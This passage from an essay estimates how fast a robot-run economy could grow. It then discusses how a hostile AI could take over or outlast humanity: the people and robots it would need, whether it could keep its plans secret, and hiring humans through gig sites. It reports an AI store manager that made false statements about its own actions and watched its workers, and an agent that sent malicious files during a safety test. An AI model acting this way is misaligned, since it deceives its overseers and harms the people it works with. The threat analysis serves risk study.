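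The last two numbers look high. A reader of Forethought's analysis pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, and that many people who lost desk jobs might prefer to live on benefits. Evidence in part 3 of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) suggests a smaller gain from better management. A factory at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average one, and Binder reckons that AI could close only about a third of that gap. This suggests that better management would multiply output by about 1.17 instead of 3, so total output would rise less than fivefold. If the manual workforce also grew by only 20%, total output would rise about threefold.

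The figure could also be higher. David Manheim objected that Davidson and Hadshar assumed ability follows a bell curve, and that the best workers might be many times better than average. Todd replied that studies of output mostly find a bell curve, except in elite knowledge work.

Even a threefold gain would raise the limit from 500,000 humanoids a year to 1.5 million if it reached the firms that make reducers. But it would happen only once, because people can work only so efficiently, and a worker with perfect instructions still can't make a gear-cutting machine run faster than its design allows.

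### Robots that build robots

In the second stage, robots can do all the physical work, including making more robots. No single robot has to copy itself, because different factories together produce everything the group needs. For example, one factory makes motors and another makes the machines that wind them.

The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. To estimate how much faster the stock could double if robots built robots, Davidson and Hadshar first imagine humanoids that copy themselves without human help and build every factory from scratch. They expect the real process to be somewhat quicker, because people would help and existing factories could switch to making robots. They note that output of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years when demand was high.

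The paper's main text puts the first doubling time at about a year, but its appendix puts it at a few years. This difference matters a lot because everything later builds on the first doubling.

Robot numbers should double faster as makers gain experience. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same factories can turn out twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. In past industries, output typically had to double between one and five times before costs halved. Suppose the first doubling of robot numbers takes a year and costs halve after every three doublings. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take 18 months and the next three take nine months. Robot numbers grow 512-fold in five and a quarter years. If the first doubling takes three years instead, the same growth takes nearly 16 years.

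This pattern can't continue forever. When Davidson and Hadshar extend it to the number of humanoids that 5% of Earth's sunlight could power, their most aggressive version gives a doubling time of less than a second. They suggest days or weeks as a more realistic eventual limit, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such comparisons weak evidence. Fruit flies prove that something complicated can copy itself quickly, but their bodies contain no steel or computer chips.

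### The growth rate of an economy without workers

Binder (2026), in part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, calculates how fast a whole economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work. He takes his data from input-output tables, where government statisticians record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950. Binder says Leontief's prediction was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

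A simple economy with invented figures shows how the method works. It has two industries, machine factories and steelworks. Robots run both, and they count as machines.

- Making one machine a year takes one machine in a factory and uses up 2 tonnes of steel.
- Making 4 tonnes of steel a year takes one machine in a steelworks.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Start with 100 machines in factories and 50 in steelworks. The steelworks make 200 tonnes a year, exactly what the factories need to make 100 new machines. Meanwhile, 15 of the 150 machines wear out, so

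growth rate = (100 − 15) ÷ 150 ≈ 0.57 a year.

If every new machine starts work as soon as it is finished, the stock grows continuously, and

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 1.2 years.

The growth rate depends on how much each industry consumes. If each machine needed 4 tonnes of steel instead of 2, half of the 150 machines would have to work in steelworks. The other 75 would make only 75 new machines a year, so the growth rate would drop to 0.4 and doubling would take 1.7 years.

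Binder does this for 398 industries, using American data from 2017. For each one, he requires that

output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + growth rate × stock of equipment.

He then finds the highest growth rate at which all 398 equations balance. This is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician who described the self-copying machine.

Today's economy grows much more slowly than the one in Binder's model, partly because extra factories would have nobody to work in them. In the model, additional robots and computers supply the labor. Binder prices a robot at $30,000 and assumes it can do any manual job around the clock. If it earned $30 an hour, it would recover its cost in about six weeks.

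He finds that output could double every 1.2 years if factories work today's hours. Running them day and night would cut this to about ten and a half months, but construction delays and more expensive mining and energy would bring it back to 1.2 years. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, doubling at today's hours would take 2.1 years. Fast growth therefore requires robots that can do the work, but they don't have to be very cheap.

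These figures assume that the economy reinvests everything it makes. If half the output went to people instead, the economy would double about every 20 months. In theoretical work, the economists Trammell and Korinek also find that automating production would raise growth dramatically, even if people still did all the research.

### Getting there from today's economy

An economy can reach this growth rate only if it has the right mix of industries, and today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. Suppose 120 of the 150 machines in the two-industry example make consumer goods, while 20 make machines and 10 make steel. The economy makes 20 new machines a year and loses 15, so the number of machines grows by only about 3% a year. If the owners keep consumer production steady and use every extra machine to make machines or steel, the number of machines takes about five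 years to double and then less than two years to double again.

In part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder finds much the same pattern with real data. Output of machinery and metals can double within months because they make up so little of today's economy. Electricity takes longest because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of equipment. If half of output is reinvested and new equipment takes half a year to start working, electricity output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. The number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

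Growth could also be faster than Binder's main estimate, because a robot economy wouldn't have to use 2017 methods. It could do without offices, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and bring back older methods that needed more workers but less equipment. Part 3 estimates that the doubling time with these changes would be four to eight months, though Binder is unsure how far machines could be simplified.

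| | Denain and Rivière | Davidson and Hadshar | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | People, under human managers | People directed by AI, then robots | Robots and AI from the start |
| Method | Wartime growth rates, factory building times and supplies of parts | Differences between workers and firms, past growth in output and falling costs | What each industry buys, owns and wears out |
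| Technology | Existing types of robot, with more factories and suppliers | Robots become cheaper with experience | 2017 methods, plus robots and AI that can replace every worker |
| Result | 1.5–3 million humanoids a year three years after demand jumps; 5–10 million plausible | About ten times today's output from AI direction; robot numbers then double in one to a few years, and faster later | Output doubles about yearly, after a first doubling that takes about four years |

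Binder checks his robot numbers against Epoch AI's, and the two are broadly similar for the first few years. This is mildly reassuring, though Binder assumes robots that can do every job on the first day, while Denain and Rivière's estimate for Epoch AI has people building the factories. A person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that his analysis shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

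### Missing parts, energy and permits

A shortage of one part can hold back production even if the part is cheap. If each robot needs a fixed number of advanced chips, and chip output doubles only every three years, robot output will eventually double only every three years too. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that weak links of this kind would moderate explosive growth.

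Reducers are less likely to be that weak link. Growing their output 10 to 30 times in three years would mean doubling it every seven to eleven months, which is fast enough for Binder's economy. Advanced chips are more worrying. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* expected them to be the main bottleneck, because chip making is very complicated and new equipment takes a long time to arrive. Binder replied that chip factories make up only a small share of all the equipment in his economy, so it could build many more of them. But he conceded that he hadn't looked into it in detail and that his broad industry categories might hide the problem. Spending more is a much weaker answer if only one firm, rather than several, knows how to make the missing machine.

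The robots themselves would use little electricity. At Binder's figure of 1 kilowatt each, 100 million robots would draw 100 gigawatts, about 3% of the world's average electricity output. Making steel, aluminium and more power stations would take far more. Binder thinks that cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and that burning enough coal to replace it would be catastrophic for the climate. Solar power with four hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time from about ten and a half months to a year and a half, but he agrees with a reader that four hours isn't enough.

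Solar panels also have to make enough energy to build their replacements. Readers of Forethought's analysis discussed a payback time of about a year for current panels. If all of their output went into making more panels, the number of panels could double in

ln 2 × 1 year ≈ 8 months.

If half of the energy went to other uses, doubling would take 16 months. One reader saw no physical reason why the payback time couldn't fall to a day or two, since duckweed grows that fast. Epoch AI also describes Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that robots could double within weeks. Energy therefore looks like a limit on the first few doublings, but engineers might loosen it later.

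Metals are less of a problem than some critics expect. Copper is the most worrying common metal, and mining enough of it to double the world's stock of equipment would take about 1.4 times as much machinery per tonne. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring.

Regulation is much harder to forecast. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examined nine objections to very fast growth and found most of them unlikely to be decisive, but left open how strong regulation would be. Todd thinks a backlash could keep robots out of many jobs, and that some institutions would demand better-than-human performance first. Binder accepts that regulation would slow growth but doubts that it could stop growth, because any country that allowed robots would quickly become much richer than those that banned them.

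His argument is a good reason to doubt that a worldwide ban would last, but it is less convincing as a defence of yearly doubling. After five doublings, officials would have 32 times as much new construction to approve each year, including mines and power lines that people nearby might not want. But a predictable wait for a permit slows growth less than an equally long construction job, because firms can apply years in advance and needn't buy much equipment until they have permission.

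### Waiting for new machines and replacing old ones

Once construction starts, delays cost more because materials sit in unfinished buildings. Say an economy would grow at rate *a* if all new equipment worked immediately, but the equipment has to wait *L* years. By the time it starts work, the economy around it has grown by a factor of *e*^(*gL*). The actual growth rate *g* is therefore lower:

*g* = *a* × *e*^(−*gL*).

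Part 3 uses this formula for a simplified economy. The average wait is about half the construction time, since builders add materials gradually. If *a* is 0.79, Binder's figure for factories that run day and night, the doubling time is about 1.0 years with six-month construction and about 1.4 years with two-year construction. China's faster building would therefore shorten each doubling by nearly five months.

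Delays also reduce the benefit of better machines. Doubling *a* would halve the doubling time if there were no delay, but with two-year construction the doubling time would fall only from about 17 months to 11. Robot crews could work all night, but concrete would still need time to harden, and a new chip factory would need a long period of adjustment before most of its chips worked.

Wear could slow growth much more if it affected all equipment. In the two-industry example, the growth rate is 0.67 minus the share of machines that wear out each year. If half of them wore out each year, doubling would take about four years, and if two-thirds did, the economy wouldn't grow at all. Real factory equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its value a year, and buildings lose only 2% to 4%. Robots may wear out much faster, but making them takes only 1.4% of output in Binder's fast-growing economy,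 so the economy could replace them often.

Fast growth also reduces the share of output needed to replace worn-out robots. If each robot lasts four years and production doubles every year, the robots that wear out this year were built when production was a sixteenth of what it is now, so replacing them would take only about 6% of output. If growth then slowed to one doubling every four years, replacements would eventually take half of output.

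Repairs take labour as well as parts. Suppose 200 million robots each work 8,000 hours a year, and each breakdown takes ten hours of labour to fix. If the robots met Beijing's target of 2,000 hours between failures, they would need about 4 million full-time repairers. Training that many people within a few years would be difficult but possible. If they broke down once for every week of continuous work, they would need nearly 50 million, and the robots would have to do most of the repairs themselves.

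## Whether weak robots protect people from a hostile AI

Weak robots would limit some of what a hostile AI might do, but not all of it. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that an AI agent had sent malicious files to real people during a safety test, according to Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026). The agent reached those people through computers, so weak robots did nothing to protect them.

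The table sorts the threats by who or what would do the physical work.

| What the AI does | Who or what does the physical work | Robots it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Causes harm through computers | Machines that are already online | None |
| Causes harm through people | People it pays, deceives or threatens | None |
| Rules a living population | Mostly people | Some, and more if people resist |
| Outlasts humanity | Robots, in every industry that supplies its chips and power | Enough to run a whole industrial base |

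Opinions differ on how many robots an AI would need to rule people. Turchin argued in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that it could rule without any robots by enslaving people. Cotra also finds it plausible that AIs could keep firm control of the world while relying on people for key physical tasks. Human dictators rely on others for physical work too, such as repairing power lines. But a dictator's soldiers sometimes change sides. An AI that relied on people would face the same risk, and it would also stop working if its electricity were cut off. Even a modest number of robots that could guard and repair data centres would make its position safer.

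In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, lists four things an AI would need to do to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt that aim, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without people to support it. Vermeer's team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The team concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but possible, and that an AI would fail if it lacked any of the four.

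Weak robots mainly affect the last of these requirements. They matter less for the second because an AI without generally capable robots could act in the physical world through human helpers, as the technology news site The Sociable notes in its summary of RAND's work.

An AI could also do terrible damage without causing extinction. Vermeer's team counted only the death of every human, so an AI that brought down civilisation and then lost its own power supply would have failed by that standard. Dependence on people would restrain such an AI only if it wanted to survive and correctly judged that it couldn't do so without them.

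### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra counts AI as having reached the milestone of self-sufficiency if the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if everyone suddenly died, starting with the chips, power stations, factories and robots they already had.

To do that, the AIs would first have to repair and eventually replace the equipment they run on. They could run more copies on the same chips by making their software more efficient, but those gains would run out. After that, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers and chips, and build more data centres and power stations. Over longer periods, they would need substitutes for materials that ran short and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

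Cotra argues that AIs would need to reach this point before they killed the last people, or they would not survive either. Byrnes's scenario of robots built from scrap suggests a weaker condition. If salvaged chips lasted for decades, an AI could learn the remaining jobs after people were gone, and it would need only enough robots at the start to build their own replacements. People would be more likely to notice robots taking over mines and chip factories than a few capable robots in the right places. But nobody has shown that robots can build working copies of themselves from scrap.

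In January 2026, Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In his debate with Cotra, Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%. If the chance were the same every year, Cotra's forecast would mean about 7% a year, and Lee's at most about 0.5% a year for the next two decades.

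Cotra expects AI to become much more intelligent, and her recent forecasts of its progress have been too cautious. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) reports that predictions she made in January were already starting to come true by March. In her January post, she gave running a profitable vending machine as an example of useful work that the best AI couldn't do at the time. Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run small businesses, had put one in charge of a vending machine at Anthropic's office. In June, its co-founder Lukas Petersson said he didn't think people could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

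This progress is weak evidence against Lee, who had already said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary intelligence within ten years. His doubts are mostly about bodies, factories and repairs.

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Makers have shipped far more of them in 2026, but probably mostly for shows, research and data collection. Lee would also look at whether robots were getting cheaper and easier to repair, and there is much less evidence of that. Cotra said she would expect the robot route to take longer if general-purpose robot control stagnated, but it improved sharply in the autumn of 2026. So far, events have done more to support Cotra's view of robot control than to settle Lee's doubts about the hardware.

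### How many people an AI would still need

The number of people an AI needs may shrink long before it reaches zero. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people. She wants someone to map every step in producing chips and power, work out which steps people still do, and track how many people are needed over time. Once that number fell to thousands or hundreds, she says, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" could be enough for an AI to take over.

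In Cotra and Lee's debate, Cotra suggested that an AI civilisation might run on millions of robots, with only thousands of people doing the leftover tasks. Lee rejected this because those tasks are spread all over the world, and someone has to be on site when a robot gets stuck. He wouldn't commit to a number, but thought it might take millions of people, or tens or hundreds of millions.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the location of the work matters. Suppose the industry behind an AI involves 10 million full-time jobs, and robots can do 99.9% of the work. Going by hours alone, that leaves

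10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000 people.

Now suppose the work happens at 50,000 mines, power stations and factories, and each needs one person on call at all times. With shifts and holidays, that takes about five people per site:

50,000 × 5 = 250,000 people.

If one team could cover 20 nearby sites, 12,500 people would be enough. Lee's point is therefore strongest where a breakdown can't wait for a team to travel. An AI could manage with even fewer people by keeping spare machines at each site or running fewer, larger sites.

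Lee also expects companies to keep pairing cheap specialised robots with people. A robot bolted to the floor might do 95% to 99% of a job, while a person carries parts to it and fixes it. Most firms have little reason to spend heavily on automating the rest. An AI that planned to outlast people would have a reason, but it would have to justify the expense to its owners or hide it.

Cotra and Lee agree that AI could direct people well before it could replace them. Cotra described unskilled workers wearing cameras and earpieces, with an AI telling them what to do. Lee thinks a whole society could run this way a decade or more before robots can cost-effectively do everything people do. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people, not the thousand Cotra suggested, and he hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

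### Know-how that nobody has written down

Lee uses the chip industry as his example of lost knowledge. He says thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as which settings prevent a particular problem on a particular machine. A hostile AI with textbooks and working machines might still lack that knowledge.

Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this work while the experts are still there, because doing so will be profitable. Cotra also argues that a generally capable AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

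How far companies go in automating their work will depend on the financial incentive. Collier, the debate's moderator, thought there was a much stronger incentive to automate chip factories than deliveries. Cotra added that demand from AI companies is already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes their chips. Lee wondered whether chip factories would run much faster without people. He guessed that companies had already automated most of the routine tasks, and that people were still there because the machines sometimes need fixing.

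Collier also asked about the thousands of less glamorous suppliers, which may have less reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take on much of that work at once, similar to how language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. This assumes physical skills will transfer between jobs as easily as those skills did.

One AI lab is already trying to record practical skill by having workers wear sensors and film repairs in people's homes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC (heating, ventilation and air conditioning) repairs across three cities*. The lab plans to use the recordings to train robots. A large collection of them could teach an AI a lot about how repairs go wrong, but video alone would miss much of what a plumber feels when a pipe joint tightens.

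An AI that learns by trial doesn't need complete recordings. Constantin, in *Rethinking AI*, doubts that papers, manuals and diagrams hold enough information for an AI to invent something that works first time. But she admits she was wrong to think AI-trained industrial robots wouldn't happen. Her doubt about first attempts is compatible with Cotra's answer, because Cotra expects early attempts to fail. The disagreement is about how long the attempts would keep failing.

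Real-world testing may be slow even for a very intelligent AI. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI has to wait for real failures before it can learn from them, and that people may not want to be its test subjects. An AI with no people around would not face that objection, but it would have nobody to replace the equipment it broke.

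Suppose a chip factory depends on 1,000 settings that nobody wrote down, and the AI needs five week-long experiments to find each one. Done one at a time, these would take

1,000 × 5 = 5,000 weeks,

or about 96 years. With 100 experiments running at once, they would take about a year. Lee's guess that a restart might take humanity decades is more plausible if faults hide one another and the AI has to find them in order. Cotra's optimism is more plausible if the AI has many working machines and can test the settings separately. Starting while the factories are still running would help a great deal, and so would having the experts there to ask.

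### Hiring people to do the physical work

An AI without good robots can hire people, and some AI agents already do. In San Francisco, Andon Labs put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop. Luna had a $100,000 budget and instructions to turn a profit, according to Moneywise, a personal finance site. AI Directory reports that Luna used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, found contractors for painting and furniture, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone. It hired two full-time employees without telling applicants that it was an AI.

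People at Andon Labs still did a good deal in the background, including signing the lease and approving large purchases. Lichtenberg reports that the company also formally employed the staff and guaranteed their pay, so nobody's livelihood depended on Luna alone.

OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) records that Luna made false statements about what it had done, watched employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of system errors. Perrigo's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026) reports that Claude had fired one of the shop's workers by August. The worker had been late to 17 of 23 shifts. Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026) explains that Claude was slow to respond because the employee handbook had dropped out of its working memory.

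At another Andon Labs business, a café in Stockholm, the AI manager ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode (company account, quoted in Willison 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). The staff supplied common sense as well as manual labor, so human workers would be valuable to an AI even if its robots were fairly good.

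AI agents can also hire people for single tasks. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets software search for workers and pay them. By December, its page *Hire humans for any task* advertised more than 787,000 profiles. Work seems to have been much scarcer, at least at first. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined 303 tasks from the site's first weeks, with openings for 12,049 workers. Workers had filled fewer than 3% of the openings, and only 14 tasks required someone to be at a particular location. An Ars Technica reporter earned nothing in two days on the site (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026).

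Software posted 99 of the 303 tasks. This doesn't prove that an AI thought of them, since a person can post through the same channels. *Rent a human*, from heise online, adds that some requests were nonsense, probably meant to add to the hype about AI agents.

Still, a few of the tasks show what an AI might buy. Mehta and Deshkumar describe one apparently automated account that offered $90 for the design of a robot's outer shell, specifying its dimensions and camera holes. The offer received 31 applications. In another case, an agent tried to hire someone in Barcelona to deliver an item to a named place at an exact time. In an account published by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the company lists later projects that include an AI-managed laundromat and data collection for robotics companies. People on the site may therefore be helping to train robots that could later do their jobs.

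All of this is evidence that AI agents can recruit people for small physical jobs, but running a power grid takes trained crews, heavy equipment and companies that already have permission to do the work. An AI could hire such companies, much as Luna hired contractors, if it had enough money and a believable reason.

### When workers would notice or refuse

The café staff noticed the problem with the eggs because they could see the whole kitchen. People doing single tasks often know much less about what their work is for. On RentAHuman, workers see a description of their task but not its purpose. Mehta and Deshkumar found that the site labelled 300 of the 303 tasks as posted by a human, including all 99 that came through the software channels.

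A larger project is harder to keep secret. If each of *n* workers has the same independent chance *p* of recognising a hostile plan and reporting it, then

chance that nobody reports it = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is one in a thousand, a project with 100 workers has about a 90% chance of staying secret, but one with 10,000 workers has about a 0.005% chance. An industrial base would need far more than 10,000 workers unless robots did nearly all the work.

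But workers might all believe the same innocent explanation. If a company says it is building robots to make money, and this is true as far as its managers know, *p* could be close to zero even with a million workers. A report also has to reach someone who believes it and can act.

The marketplace can sometimes spot an abusive task more easily than the worker can. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules on the 303 tasks. The rules flagged 52, of which the researchers had already judged 51 to be abusive. They warn that a more careful poster could evade the rules by rewording requests, which an intelligent AI would presumably do.

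Workers who discovered a hostile AI's plan could refuse to continue, and a strike would do the most damage in jobs that robots couldn't take over. Threats might keep some people at work. Pay would too, but only while there was something to buy. An AI that had wrecked the economy would need to feed and protect its workers, and would depend on them when they had the most reason to turn against it. Workers would therefore have real power over the AI, as long as enough of them understood what was happening and could act together.

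### A build-up in plain sight

An AI that wanted to do without people would need a lot of robots. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Turchin argued that people would notice a conventional robot industry and attack it before the AI could finish it. The industry would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy, and until then the AI would depend on a few data centres and a constant supply of electricity.

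This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could build such an industry in secret. But it depends on people recognising the industry as a threat when they see it, and they might be investing in it instead. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and their equipment suppliers to race to automate as soon as AI can do the work, because automation would make production faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Companies would then build the industry in public, and governments might well subsidise it, as they already have in China.

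Robots that are safe when people buy them could become dangerous after a software update, as RAND has warned. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) worry most about robots that combine mobility and dexterity with enough onboard computing to act independently.

Today's robots rarely have all three. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is far too large to run on board a robot, so people could stop a robot that depended on it by cutting the connection or shutting down the data centre. Neither step would stop a robot that ran a smaller model on board. A captured fleet would also wear out unless the AI controlled the spare parts and repair crews.

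To reduce the danger, Vermeer and colleagues recommend designing robots for safety from the start, favouring specialised machines, requiring minimum security standards and banning the riskiest combinations of abilities. They concede that almost any broad restriction on what robots can do would make a country's economy less competitive. They want governments to start work on these rules now, because it will probably be too late once the technology has arrived.

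Waiting could also make it harder for people to take the work back. Vermeer and colleagues point out that if robots did much of the repair work, a country might lack the trained people to restore its infrastructure after an attack. There may be no clear moment when this dependence becomes dangerous. Cotra expects a period in which robots do much of the work, people still do scattered tasks, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are.

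Turchin's argument depends on people recognising the danger while they can still stop it, whereas the reply depends on robots being useful enough for companies to buy them in huge numbers. Today's clumsy humanoids are not that useful. As robots improve, companies will have more reason to build them, and the protection Turchin describes will weaken.

### Machines much smaller than robots

An AI might avoid some of these problems with microscopic machines that copy themselves, as bacteria do. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Cotra suggested that superintelligent AIs could direct people and robots in laboratories to develop such machines, which would be partly biological. She finds it hard to argue that the chance of this is very low. Turchin considers molecular machines the best candidate for an infrastructure that doesn't need people, partly because they could grow quickly and escape notice. He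 also considered ordinary robots because he knows that many people find molecular machines implausible.

Lee thinks enough intelligent AIs would probably find a solution, but that developing such a different technology might take decades. He compares the problem to flight. Aeroplanes are better than birds in some ways, yet engineers are nowhere near building a machine with a bird's energy efficiency and ability to land on a branch.

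Bacteria show that tiny self-copying machines are physically possible. They are much weaker evidence that anyone could soon design such machines to maintain data centres or make chips, because evolution had billions of years of trial and error and never had to produce anything that does either job. Nobody knows how fast a superintelligence could design them. Someone would also have to do the laboratory work, and until it succeeded, the AI would still need people or capable robots.
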